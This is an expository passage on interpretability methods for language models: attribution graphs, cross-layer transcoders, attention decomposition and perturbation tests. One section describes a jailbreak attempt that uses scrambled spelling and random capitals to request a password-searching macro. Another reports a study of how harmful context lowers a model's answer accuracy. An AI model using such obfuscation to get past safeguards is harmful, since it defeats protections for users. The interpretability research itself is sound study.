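A high score does not guarantee a readable explanation, because both scores count every feature as explained, even if no one can tell what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues consider the mismatch between their labels and what activates the features to be a major source of error in its own right. For example, they grouped one feature under Michael Jordan although it activates more strongly on the word "synergy".

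### What pruning does to the scores

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total influence (80 percent by default). It then removes weak edges similarly, with a 98 percent threshold. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

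When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. The completeness score therefore falls as the graph gets smaller, as it does for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

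A removed feature differs from an error node because researchers could restore it and look up what it responds to. But a reader of the 27-node graph sees much less of the computation than a score for the full graph would suggest. The simplified diagrams in publications, where boxes stand for groups of features, leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave these diagrams unscored because they often omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that detect that the prompt is a maths problem.

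### Cross-Layer TopK

In the newest comparison of dictionaries by these scores, from November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, each with 32,768 features per layer. Features in all four can write to later layers, and the CLTs differ mainly in their method for selecting active features.

With JumpReLU, a penalty during training controls the number of active features only indirectly. TopK methods set the number directly by keeping the features with the highest values and setting the rest to zero. "Per-Layer TopK" keeps ten features in each of the 36 layers, whereas "Cross-Layer TopK" ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top 360. "Cross-Layer BatchTopK" also ranks features across all the tokens in a training batch. It can't do this for a single prompt, so it uses fixed thresholds instead.

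A shared budget helps because some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. With ten features each, the first few layers had an FVU of 5 to 12 percent, while layers 15 to 19 exceeded 40 percent. Cross-Layer TopK gave more than 14 features per token to layer 16 and fewer than one to the last layer, where features from earlier layers already do much of the work. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the graph scores over 100 prompts:

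| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK has the highest scores, but its error nodes still account for 38 percent of the influence on the output. JumpReLU has the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths through features. Replacement scores, like reconstruction errors, are therefore hard to judge without knowing the number of active features.

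The JumpReLU result is probably not the method's best, because about 41 percent of its features had stopped activating and training never reached the intended sparsity. Zhuo and colleagues also used a different penalty from the one in Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs. The comparison between the two TopK methods with 360 features is fairer, since they differ only in how they select features. The gain there is 0.04 in the replacement score and 0.008 in the completeness score.

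Scores from different studies are hard to compare. On the "telephone" prompt, the CLT of Ameisen and colleagues had a replacement score of 0.61, close to Cross-Layer TopK's average of 0.617, but its completeness score was only 0.80, against an average of 0.902. Longer paths explain the difference, since a walk in the graphs for the 36-layer Qwen model takes nearly four steps on average. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These higher scores don't show that their CLTs are better dictionaries, because the models are smaller than Qwen3-8B and the CLTs left 20 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained, about as much as Cross-Layer TopK did.

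### A refusal that cannot be traced

Averages over ordinary text can hide prompts on which the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request to Claude 3.5 Haiku for an Office macro that searches a computer for passwords. Most of the request uses scrambled spelling and random capitals, as in "pASWORdS", to get around the model's safety training, but Haiku still refuses.

The attribution graph contains features related to refusal at the point where the answer begins, so the last part of the computation is visible. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers can't trace the refusal back to the prompt or find out how the model recognised the request as harmful.

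Ameisen and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the CLT saw little text of this kind in training and probably reconstructs the MLPs poorly on it. The example matters for safety research because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts. An average score over random passages from the Pile gives little information about such prompts, so researchers need to compute the scores for the prompt they want to explain.

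### Improving the dictionary

One response to a graph with many error nodes is to train a larger dictionary. In the experiments of Zhuo and colleagues, doubling the number of features lowered the FVU by about 11 percent of its value, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9 percent. If the first trend continued, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features. They measured that trend only between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer, so this estimate is rough.

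Such growth would take a lot of memory and compute. The CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base need 666 decoder matrices for their 36 layers and have about 94 billion parameters in total, more than ten times as many as the model they explain. Skipping the decoders of inactive features cut the time per training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds on 128 GPUs, but it doesn't make the dictionary smaller. Larger dictionaries also have narrower features, and more active features make the graphs harder to read.

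Researchers can also train the dictionary on text closer to the prompts they want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues trained the CLT for Haiku on a mix of pretraining and finetuning data. Zhuo and colleagues combined pretraining text, written-out reasoning and instruction data in a ratio of 5:2:1. Neither group reports how much the mix improved the graphs. For scrambled requests, researchers would have to add scrambled text and train again, which requires knowing in advance which kinds of unusual text matter. If the number of features is fixed, using some for scrambled spelling also leaves fewer for everything else.

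A third possibility is to train the dictionary on the replacement score, but Draye and colleagues found this unstable and instead minimize reconstruction error as a proxy. The score is also slow to compute because it requires an attribution graph for each prompt, with a backward pass for every active feature.

Even stable training might not give better explanations, because a dictionary's replacement score can rise without its errors shrinking. In the toy network, the second transcoder's single feature writes 0.9 to the output. Replacing it with two features that write 8.4 and −7.5 would keep the same combined effect and leave both error terms unchanged. But the score uses absolute values, so the error terms would make up a smaller share of the total, and the score would rise from 0.90 to 0.93. A sparsity penalty discourages such pairs but doesn't rule them out.

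### Building the graph from neurons

Researchers can avoid error nodes by using the MLP's own neurons as the nodes of the graph. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' activations times their output vectors, plus a constant, so a graph that keeps every neuron has no error. Both scores are then 1 by construction, which isn't evidence of a good explanation, just as a local replacement model's exact match with the original model isn't.

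Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons per token, so a readable graph can include only a tiny fraction of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how few are enough for subject-verb agreement. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between a singular and a plural verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all others to their average activation. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly.

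This is far fewer than earlier work suggested, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two changes in method. Earlier comparisons, including that of Marks and colleagues, treated the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as "neurons", which made circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, and they estimated each neuron's effect more accurately. With both changes, neurons gave circuits about as small as SAE features did. They did not compare neurons with transcoders, and the result covers only one narrow grammatical choice in sentences built from templates. Their "completeness" score measures how much of the model's preference survives when the circuit is removed, so the best value is 0.

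The way neurons were selected may also help explain why they did worse than transcoders in the tests by Ameisen and colleagues. These tests dropped neurons whose activation was below a fixed threshold, which removes all negative activations and ignores how much each neuron matters for the output being explained. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept strong negative activations, and their results were more favourable to neurons.

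Neuron graphs replace error nodes with other approximations. A transcoder bypasses the nonlinearity inside the MLP, but a path through neurons has to go through it. Arora and colleagues make this step linear by freezing part of each neuron's activation function at its value on the prompt, along with the attention patterns and normalization denominators. The graph then can't explain why the frozen part of the activation function had that value. Where the MLP multiplies two signals, they assign half of the effect to each.

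The neurons that researchers leave out of a graph are also easy to overlook. *ADAG* (2026), an automatic system for tracing and describing circuits, keeps only neurons whose effect exceeds a set fraction of the output scores. Its graphs consist of tokens, neurons and outputs, with no node for the neurons it dropped. A graph can therefore have no error nodes and still be less complete than one that has many.

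In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. They could describe most neurons briefly. Given such a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Some neurons had several unrelated meanings.

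A neuron can look more confusing than it is if researchers consider only what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. However, facts were spread over many neurons, and many of those neurons usually had to be changed before the model got a fact wrong. A neuron graph of a single fact may therefore need many more nodes than a transcoder graph.

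A CLT can fail on scrambled text if its training data contained too little of it, a problem neurons avoid because they require no training. But in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons they selected to detect harmful text usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

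## What frozen attention leaves unexplained

An attribution graph can have few error nodes and still omit the main step of a computation. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why information moved from one token position to another.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

The work of an attention head has two halves. The query-key (QK) circuit computes the attention pattern, and the value-output (OV) circuit sets what the head copies:

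$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The head computes a score for position $i$ and each position $j$ that it reads from. The first formula gives this attention score, which depends on the residual stream at both positions, a fixed matrix and the head's width $d$. The second turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the third gives the head's output.

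Freezing replaces $A_{ij}$ with its value recorded on the prompt, so the first two formulas are no longer computed. Unless position $i$ attends to itself, $x_i$ affects the output only through those formulas. A feature that directs a head to an earlier position therefore gets no edge for doing so.

Suppose that a head gives three positions scores of 4, 1 and 1, which produce attention weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. If 3 of the first position's 4 points come from a match between one query feature and one key feature, all three weights would be 0.33 without that match. The match nearly triples every edge that runs through this head from the first position, yet the graph attributes those edges entirely to the features that the head copied. A similar omission may explain why the word "National" has little influence in the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Ameisen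 and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

A global replacement model recomputes all three formulas, so changing a feature can change the attention pattern. But it keeps the original heads, which compute their scores from dense vectors. The model includes the QK half but doesn't break it into features.

### Two answers without a reason

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output and to features that promote "Sally". These edges show that the answer came from the earlier token, but not why the model attended to that token rather than another.

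The likely mechanism is induction, in which a head finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and copies it. The key fact, that "Aunt" came before "Sally", acts through the QK circuit. Earlier methods could show this in small models without MLPs, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a step backwards.

A reader can guess the missing step in induction, but it is harder to guess in a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes from the token "B" and from a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Through further manual work, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were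 crucial. The researchers could only conjecture how these features led the model to choose the letter.

The replacement score doesn't detect this kind of gap. In the "Sally" graph, a walk backwards from the output along the direct edge reaches a token without passing through an error node, so the path counts as fully explained. A graph could get a perfect score and still leave out the choice between the options.

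### Attention scores as pairs of features

One remedy is to break the scores themselves into features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the residual stream at each position as a sum of SAE features, a bias $b$ and an error $e$, and multiply out:

$$\sqrt{d}\; s_{ij} = \Big(\sum_m a_m v_m + b + e_i\Big)^{\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_n a_n v_n + b + e_j\Big)$$

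Here $a_m$ and $a_n$ are the feature activations at the two positions, and $v_m$ and $v_n$ are the features' decoder vectors. Each pair of a query feature and a key feature contributes one term, which can raise or lower the score. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for each pair of positions, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

A large term in an attention score doesn't always affect where the head attends, because attention weights depend on differences between scores. For example, the product of a query feature with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every position's score, apart from normalization, and cancels out. To explain why a head attended to one position, researchers also have to examine its scores for the others, and the method doesn't yet identify the important competing positions automatically. In many models, the scores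 also depend on positional information that the residual stream doesn't contain.

Researchers also need to know which heads carry a given edge. A signal between transcoder features several layers apart can pass through a different head, or none, at each layer. With 12 heads per layer and 10 layers in between, there are $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, possible paths. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed SAE features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and they can compute each head's share directly. The drawback is that the edges have to pass through the real MLPs, as in earlier circuits built from SAEs. Two alternatives that used dictionaries for the attention layers accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

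For "Aunt Sally", the method recovers both steps of induction. First, a query feature for first names on "Sally" matches a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and the head copies the information that this is an aunt's name. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the patterns of the remaining heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

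In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads tend to read from tokens with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. This explains how the model gets from recognising the right option to giving its letter. But the "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for the end of the war, and error nodes hide their inputs from other tokens.

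A yes-or-no question shows how misleading it can be to ignore the heads. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the two answers receive strong inputs from the word "banana". The answer depends on which heads carry these inputs, and the differences between the inputs themselves don't explain it. "Concordance heads" read from "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance heads" do so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in only the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

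This method still needs error terms for both queries and keys, so the exact sum is again no evidence of a good dictionary. It also doesn't produce a model that can run on its own, because the SAEs only describe activations that the underlying model has computed. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), instead splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable subspaces.

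### How harmful intent changes an answer

The pair method has also helped explain a safety-related behaviour. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions it was given. When researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. They call this effect harm pressure.

They tested three explanations. The first was that the harmful context changes which answer the model treats as true, but "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option in 93 percent of cases. The second was that the usual heads still select the right option and a later layer reverses the choice, but those heads no longer read reliably from the right option.

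The remaining possibility was interference with attention itself. A "refuse-and-redirect" feature becomes active on the query side. In ordinary text, this feature accompanies replies that decline a harmful request and offer something else. It interacts negatively with key features that detect harm, which lowers the attention score. In a typical answer-selecting head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The same query feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features.

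Suppressing this one feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that it acts through attention. A graph with frozen attention patterns could show which option a letter came from, but not that a refusal feature had shifted the heads' attention away from the other option.

How the harm features act through the keys is less clear. They must lower the right option's score more than the wrong option's, because lowering both equally would leave the ratio of the two attention weights unchanged. But suppressing the identified harm feature on the right option didn't reliably restore the right answer, while adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent. The signal may be spread over several features or layers, and part of it may lie in the error terms, which also interact with the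 refusal feature in ways the researchers haven't worked out. They present the study as preliminary. Like the work it builds on, it needs error terms and doesn't offer a replacement model that can run on its own.

### Replacing attention with sparse parts

A more ambitious remedy is to replace attention layers with interpretable components, as transcoders do for MLPs. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts at Anthropic in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate an attention layer and found some heads that seemed to perform induction, but training problems kept the results messy. Their "multi-token transcoders", which learn features that move between positions, worked better, but they reuse the original attention patterns and so can't explain them. The team also tried to rebuild the patterns directly from pairs of simple query and key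 features, but the reconstructions did not match the originals closely enough.

A single function may be spread over several attention heads, which researchers call attention superposition. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each multi-token feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. Explaining one head's pattern may therefore explain only part of a function.

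*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2025), made the imitation approach work on Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, each replacement layer, called Lorsa, has about 6,000 heads instead of 12, with 64 active at each token. Each head reads one direction and writes one direction, so its output is as simple as that of a transcoder feature. One head performs induction only for the word "you", a function spread almost equally over two of the original heads.

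Lorsa computes its own attention patterns, but its QK half is less sparse than its OV half. Making the queries and keys narrower than in the original heads hurt performance, so He and colleagues kept them at full width and, in Pythia, shared them across groups of 64 heads. Researchers still have to list pairs of features to explain why a Lorsa head attends to a position.

In February 2026, the research group OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders into "complete replacement models", according to its software package *Llamascopium*. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that draws the corresponding graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the main feature pairs behind each attention node. Lorsa and the transcoders both compute their outputs from the residual stream, so a complete replacement model can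 in principle run on its own. Without error terms, though, it would accumulate errors from both the attention layers and the MLPs, so matching the original model exactly on a prompt requires error terms for both.

Two studies of GPT-2 avoid a separate dictionary for attention. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained the model itself to use as few attention connections as possible while keeping its loss near a set target. They gave each connection a gate that is either open or closed. After retraining, 0.22 percent of connections stayed active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

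The researchers then trained CLTs on the original and the sparse model and compared attribution graphs. To account for 90 percent of an edge, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer position pairs. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the effect from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of the five heads depended on features for "opposite" and "large".

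The sparse model can run on its own because it is an ordinary language model with its real MLPs. Its graphs still need error terms because the CLTs have replacement scores of just over 80 percent. The larger problem is that the sparse model is a different network from the original GPT-2. It makes similar predictions, but GPT-2 uses many more connections, and training may have replaced GPT-2's mechanism with a simpler one.

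*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* comes closest to a free-running replacement. It replaces all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 Small with products of two sparse matrices and uses no error terms. Errors accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90, which finetuning lowered to 3.44. The finetuning trained the replacement to predict text rather than to agree with GPT-2, so it doesn't ensure that their mechanisms match. The loss figures in the two GPT-2 studies come from different texts, so they aren't comparable.

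In one attention head, the sparse version reproduced the original pattern closely, with an average KL divergence of 0.04. Removing a single query unit sent most of the attention to the first token and raised the divergence to 2.5. The unit matters for this head, but the researchers chose the example because its interaction was strong, and such units don't necessarily have a readable meaning.

### A test for frozen-attention graphs

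Ameisen and colleagues consider their graphs useful when attention is not the "crux" of the computation. Attention may be the crux when the prompt already contains both the answer and competing answers, and the graph's strongest edges run straight from the answer to the output. But attention can still matter when the answer isn't in the prompt. When Haiku gives the opposite of the French word "petit", the prompt doesn't contain the answer "grand", but suppressing "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads made Haiku predict synonyms of "petit" instead.

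Swapping attention patterns between two prompts gives a more direct test:

1. Write a second prompt with the same number of tokens and a different answer, changing as little as possible. In the question about World War II, exchanging 1945 and 1865 makes C the right answer.
2. Run the underlying model on the second prompt and record its attention patterns.
3. Run it on the first prompt with these patterns in place of its own.

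If the answer changes from B to C, the attention patterns determine the choice, and a graph that holds them fixed will leave out the main step. If the answer stays at B, the choice probably depends on what the heads copy or on the MLPs, both of which a graph can show. Swapping every pattern at once may disrupt the model so much that it gives neither answer. Researchers can then repeat the test, swapping patterns only in the heads with the strongest edges to the output.

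## Testing a local replacement model by perturbing it

A local replacement model reproduces every activation on its prompt, but it may use a different mechanism from the underlying model. To check this, researchers change something in both models, usually a feature's activation, and compare the effects on later layers. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

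### Removing a feature from the toy network

The two-layer toy network shows how the models can come apart. Its real layers compute $0.5x$ and $x - 0.5$, its transcoders compute $0.4x$ and $0.6x$, and both error terms are 0.1 for an input of 1. Suppose that a researcher removes the 0.4 that feature 1 writes to the residual stream. The matching change in the real network is to subtract 0.4 from the first layer's output:

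| | Local replacement model | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| Output of layer one | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Residual stream after layer one | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Output of layer two | 0.66 + 0.1 = 0.76 | 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.60 |
| Final output | 1.86 | 1.70 |

Both networks gave 2.5 before the change. The local replacement model therefore predicts a drop of 0.64, while the real drop is 0.80.

The gap arises in layer two, where the error term stays at 0.1 although the input has changed. On the new input, the transcoder gives 0.66 and the real layer gives 0.60, so the correct error term would now be −0.06. Like a Taylor approximation, the local replacement model matches the real model less closely away from the original input.

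A language model can also depart from the prediction because features that were inactive on the prompt may become active and counteract the perturbation, and because the real normalization denominators change.

### Constrained and iterative patching

Removing a per-layer transcoder feature is simple because the feature writes to only one MLP output. A CLT feature can write to several, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that subtracting its decoder vectors layer by layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice.

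Suppose a CLT feature in the toy network reads the original input and writes 0.4 to layer one and 0.9 to layer two. Removing it should lower the output by 1.3, from 2.5 to 1.2. But subtracting 0.4 in layer one also lowers the real second layer's output from 1.0 to 0.6, because that layer reads what the first one wrote. Subtracting the feature's 0.9 in layer two then brings the final output down to 0.8.

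Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers for the intervention.
3. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, add the change in the feature's contribution to the recorded MLP output, $y^{\ell} + (a'_s - a_s)\,W^{\ell_s \to \ell}_{\text{dec},s}$, where $a_s$ is the feature's original activation and $a'_s$ the new one.
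4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let all later MLPs respond normally.

The attention patterns stay at their recorded values throughout, so the experiment can't detect effects that a feature has by redirecting attention.

The range determines what the experiment tests. If it covers only layer one of the toy network, the real second layer responds to the perturbation, and the output is 1.70. If it covers both layers, no real MLP can respond, so the output is 1.2, exactly as the CLT predicts.

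In the 18-layer model's graph for the acronym "DAG", features for the word "Analytics" act mostly through other features in layer 13 and later, which promote the letters of the answer. Suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore have the largest effect when the range ends shortly before layer 13. A longer range holds constant the outputs of the features that would pass the effect on.

Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond. After each change, it recomputes the features that read the altered residual stream, and these pass the change on to later ones. But the transcoders produce these responses, not the real MLPs. If applied to both layers of the toy network with the error terms in place, iterative patching would return 1.86, the prediction that the experiment is supposed to check. Repeated encoding and decoding also lets errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues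 therefore prefer constrained patching for checking graphs.

### Why direct edges pass almost any test

If researchers remove a source feature's output from the real model while keeping attention frozen, the target's input changes by almost exactly the weight of the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues write that this agreement is certain if the patching range ends at the target's layer.

In the first experiment above, the preactivation of feature 2 fell from 1.5 to 1.1 in both networks, which matches its incoming edge of 0.4. The useless transcoders from earlier sections, $-3x$ and $7x$, pass the same test. Removing the first feature's contribution of −3 raises the second feature's preactivation from 1.5 to 4.5 in both networks. But the local replacement model predicts a final output of 26.5, while the real network gives 8.5.

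An informative experiment therefore has to follow at least two edges in a row. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C. If researchers suppress A, the fall in B is not evidence for the graph, but a fall in C is, provided that the real MLPs between B and C were free to respond, because they had to turn the change in their input into the change the graph predicts. Indirect effects like the fall in C are called knock-on effects.

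A graph also predicts which features a perturbation should have little effect on. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the graph shows one path from the word "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing the features on either path strongly affected the prediction "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the features on the other path, which is consistent with the two paths running in parallel.

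### How well graphs predict perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues also removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's prediction changed, using the KL divergence. A feature's influence on the output, summed over all paths in the graph, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did. The feature's activation alone was the worst predictor.

They then took pairs of features, removed the earlier feature in its own layer and the next two, and recorded the relative change in the later feature's activation. The rank correlation between the graph's influence score and this change averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked all pairs in the same order.

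This is a good result, but it probably overstates how well graphs predict knock-on effects, because the influence scores include direct edges, which nearly always agree. The test also used absolute values, so it could not show whether the graph correctly predicts which features rise and which fall.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which studies another kind of dictionary, suggests that the signs of edge weights are usually right, at least for strong edges. It tests the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of 300 conversations by adding a small vector in the source feature's decoder direction and measuring the change in the target's preactivation. The sign of the change matched the sign of the edge weight for nearly 100 percent of the edges, and for at least 95 percent in every graph. The correlation between edge weights and measured effects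 fell as the conversations grew from two turns to six. These edges are gradient approximations, not exact parts of a local replacement model, so the result applies only loosely to such models.

In their most demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement model at a single token position, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in all the activations at each later layer. They used random directions, encoder directions and changes to earlier features. They consider the last kind closest to what happens in normal use.

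One layer after the perturbation, the predicted and real changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so the figures are consistent with a predicted change that is about the right size but somewhat off in direction.

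Agreement then decayed from layer to layer, as expected from the error recursion. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, slightly more so with larger dictionaries. Errors in the size of the change were much more severe, and were also worse with larger dictionaries. Better reconstruction therefore did not lead to more accurate responses to perturbations.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the wrong effect sizes. In the underlying model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream also raises the denominator, which dampens the effect on later layers. The local replacement model keeps the old denominator, so it lacks this damping.

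Per-layer transcoders and CLTs gave broadly similar cosine similarities. One layer after the perturbation, the per-layer transcoders had lower squared error than the CLTs, but with the largest dictionaries their error grew somewhat faster over several layers.

### Why the case studies still succeeded

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems at odds with their case studies, in which interventions mostly had the predicted effects. Part of the explanation is that the case studies were much less demanding tests of the graphs. The researchers usually perturbed a supernode (a group of related features) and checked only whether other groups and the output moved in the right direction. They also tried several patching ranges and kept the one with the largest effect. Predictions are reasonably good for the first few layers after a perturbation, which may be enough for this kind of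 check. In principle, a graph predicts the effect of any feature on any other, but the case studies did not test predictions that precise.

In one arithmetic example, the graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

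The interventions were also unusually strong. Setting a feature to zero often did too little to change the output, so the researchers set features to −1 times their original activation or to a larger negative multiple. On the acronym prompt, suppressing the group that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect at −1 times its original activation but a clear effect at −5 times. That group contained one feature, while the corresponding group for D contained six. To switch on a feature that was inactive on the prompt, the researchers often used activations well above its normal range.

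They suspect that strong interventions are necessary because each experiment captures only part of a mechanism. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) supports this for CLTs on two open models. Most features had no effect when removed individually. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect, which the paper attributes to redundancy among CLT features. If several features do the same job, grouping them is reasonable.

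But a large intervention also moves the activations far from the point where the local replacement model is exact. A strong enough push towards or away from an answer may change the output even if the graph's intermediate steps are wrong. The details of an ablation matter in older circuit research too. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways these experiments vary and finds that scores are highly sensitive to them.

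### The charge that CLTs skip steps

A CLT feature can write to a late layer without reading anything the layers in between have computed. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Georg Lange and colleagues, 2026) argues that CLTs therefore tend to turn multi-step circuits into single-step ones.

They built a network by hand so that its mechanism was known. It has two MLP layers and computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

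$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the network perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real layer does. The CLT used no second-layer features. Its first layer worked as a lookup table, with four features for the four inputs that make the expression true and four for cases where one of the pairs fails. These features wrote the final answer directly.

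For $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, the real network has $e = g = 1$ and $i = 1$. If a researcher perturbs the network by setting $e$ to zero, the real second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$. The CLT still predicts 1, because its features read only the original inputs. Its error terms don't correct this prediction, since they are all zero.

Removing the CLT's own feature for this input would not reveal that the graph lacks the intermediate step. Without the feature's contributions to $e$ and $g$, the real second layer gives 0, and the CLT also predicts 0 because the same feature wrote the answer. To detect a skipped step, researchers have to perturb the intermediate quantity itself.

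Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the sparsity penalty, which rises a good deal when another feature activates in a later layer but only a little when an already active feature writes to more layers. The usual penalty measures all of a feature's decoder vectors together, so nine vectors of length 1 have a joint length of only 3 and add far less to the penalty than nine separate features would.

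The evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders, also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers supplied nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the predicted token, while the contribution of per-layer transcoders built up evenly with depth. The two Gemma dictionaries came from different research groups, so other differences in training may partly explain this result.

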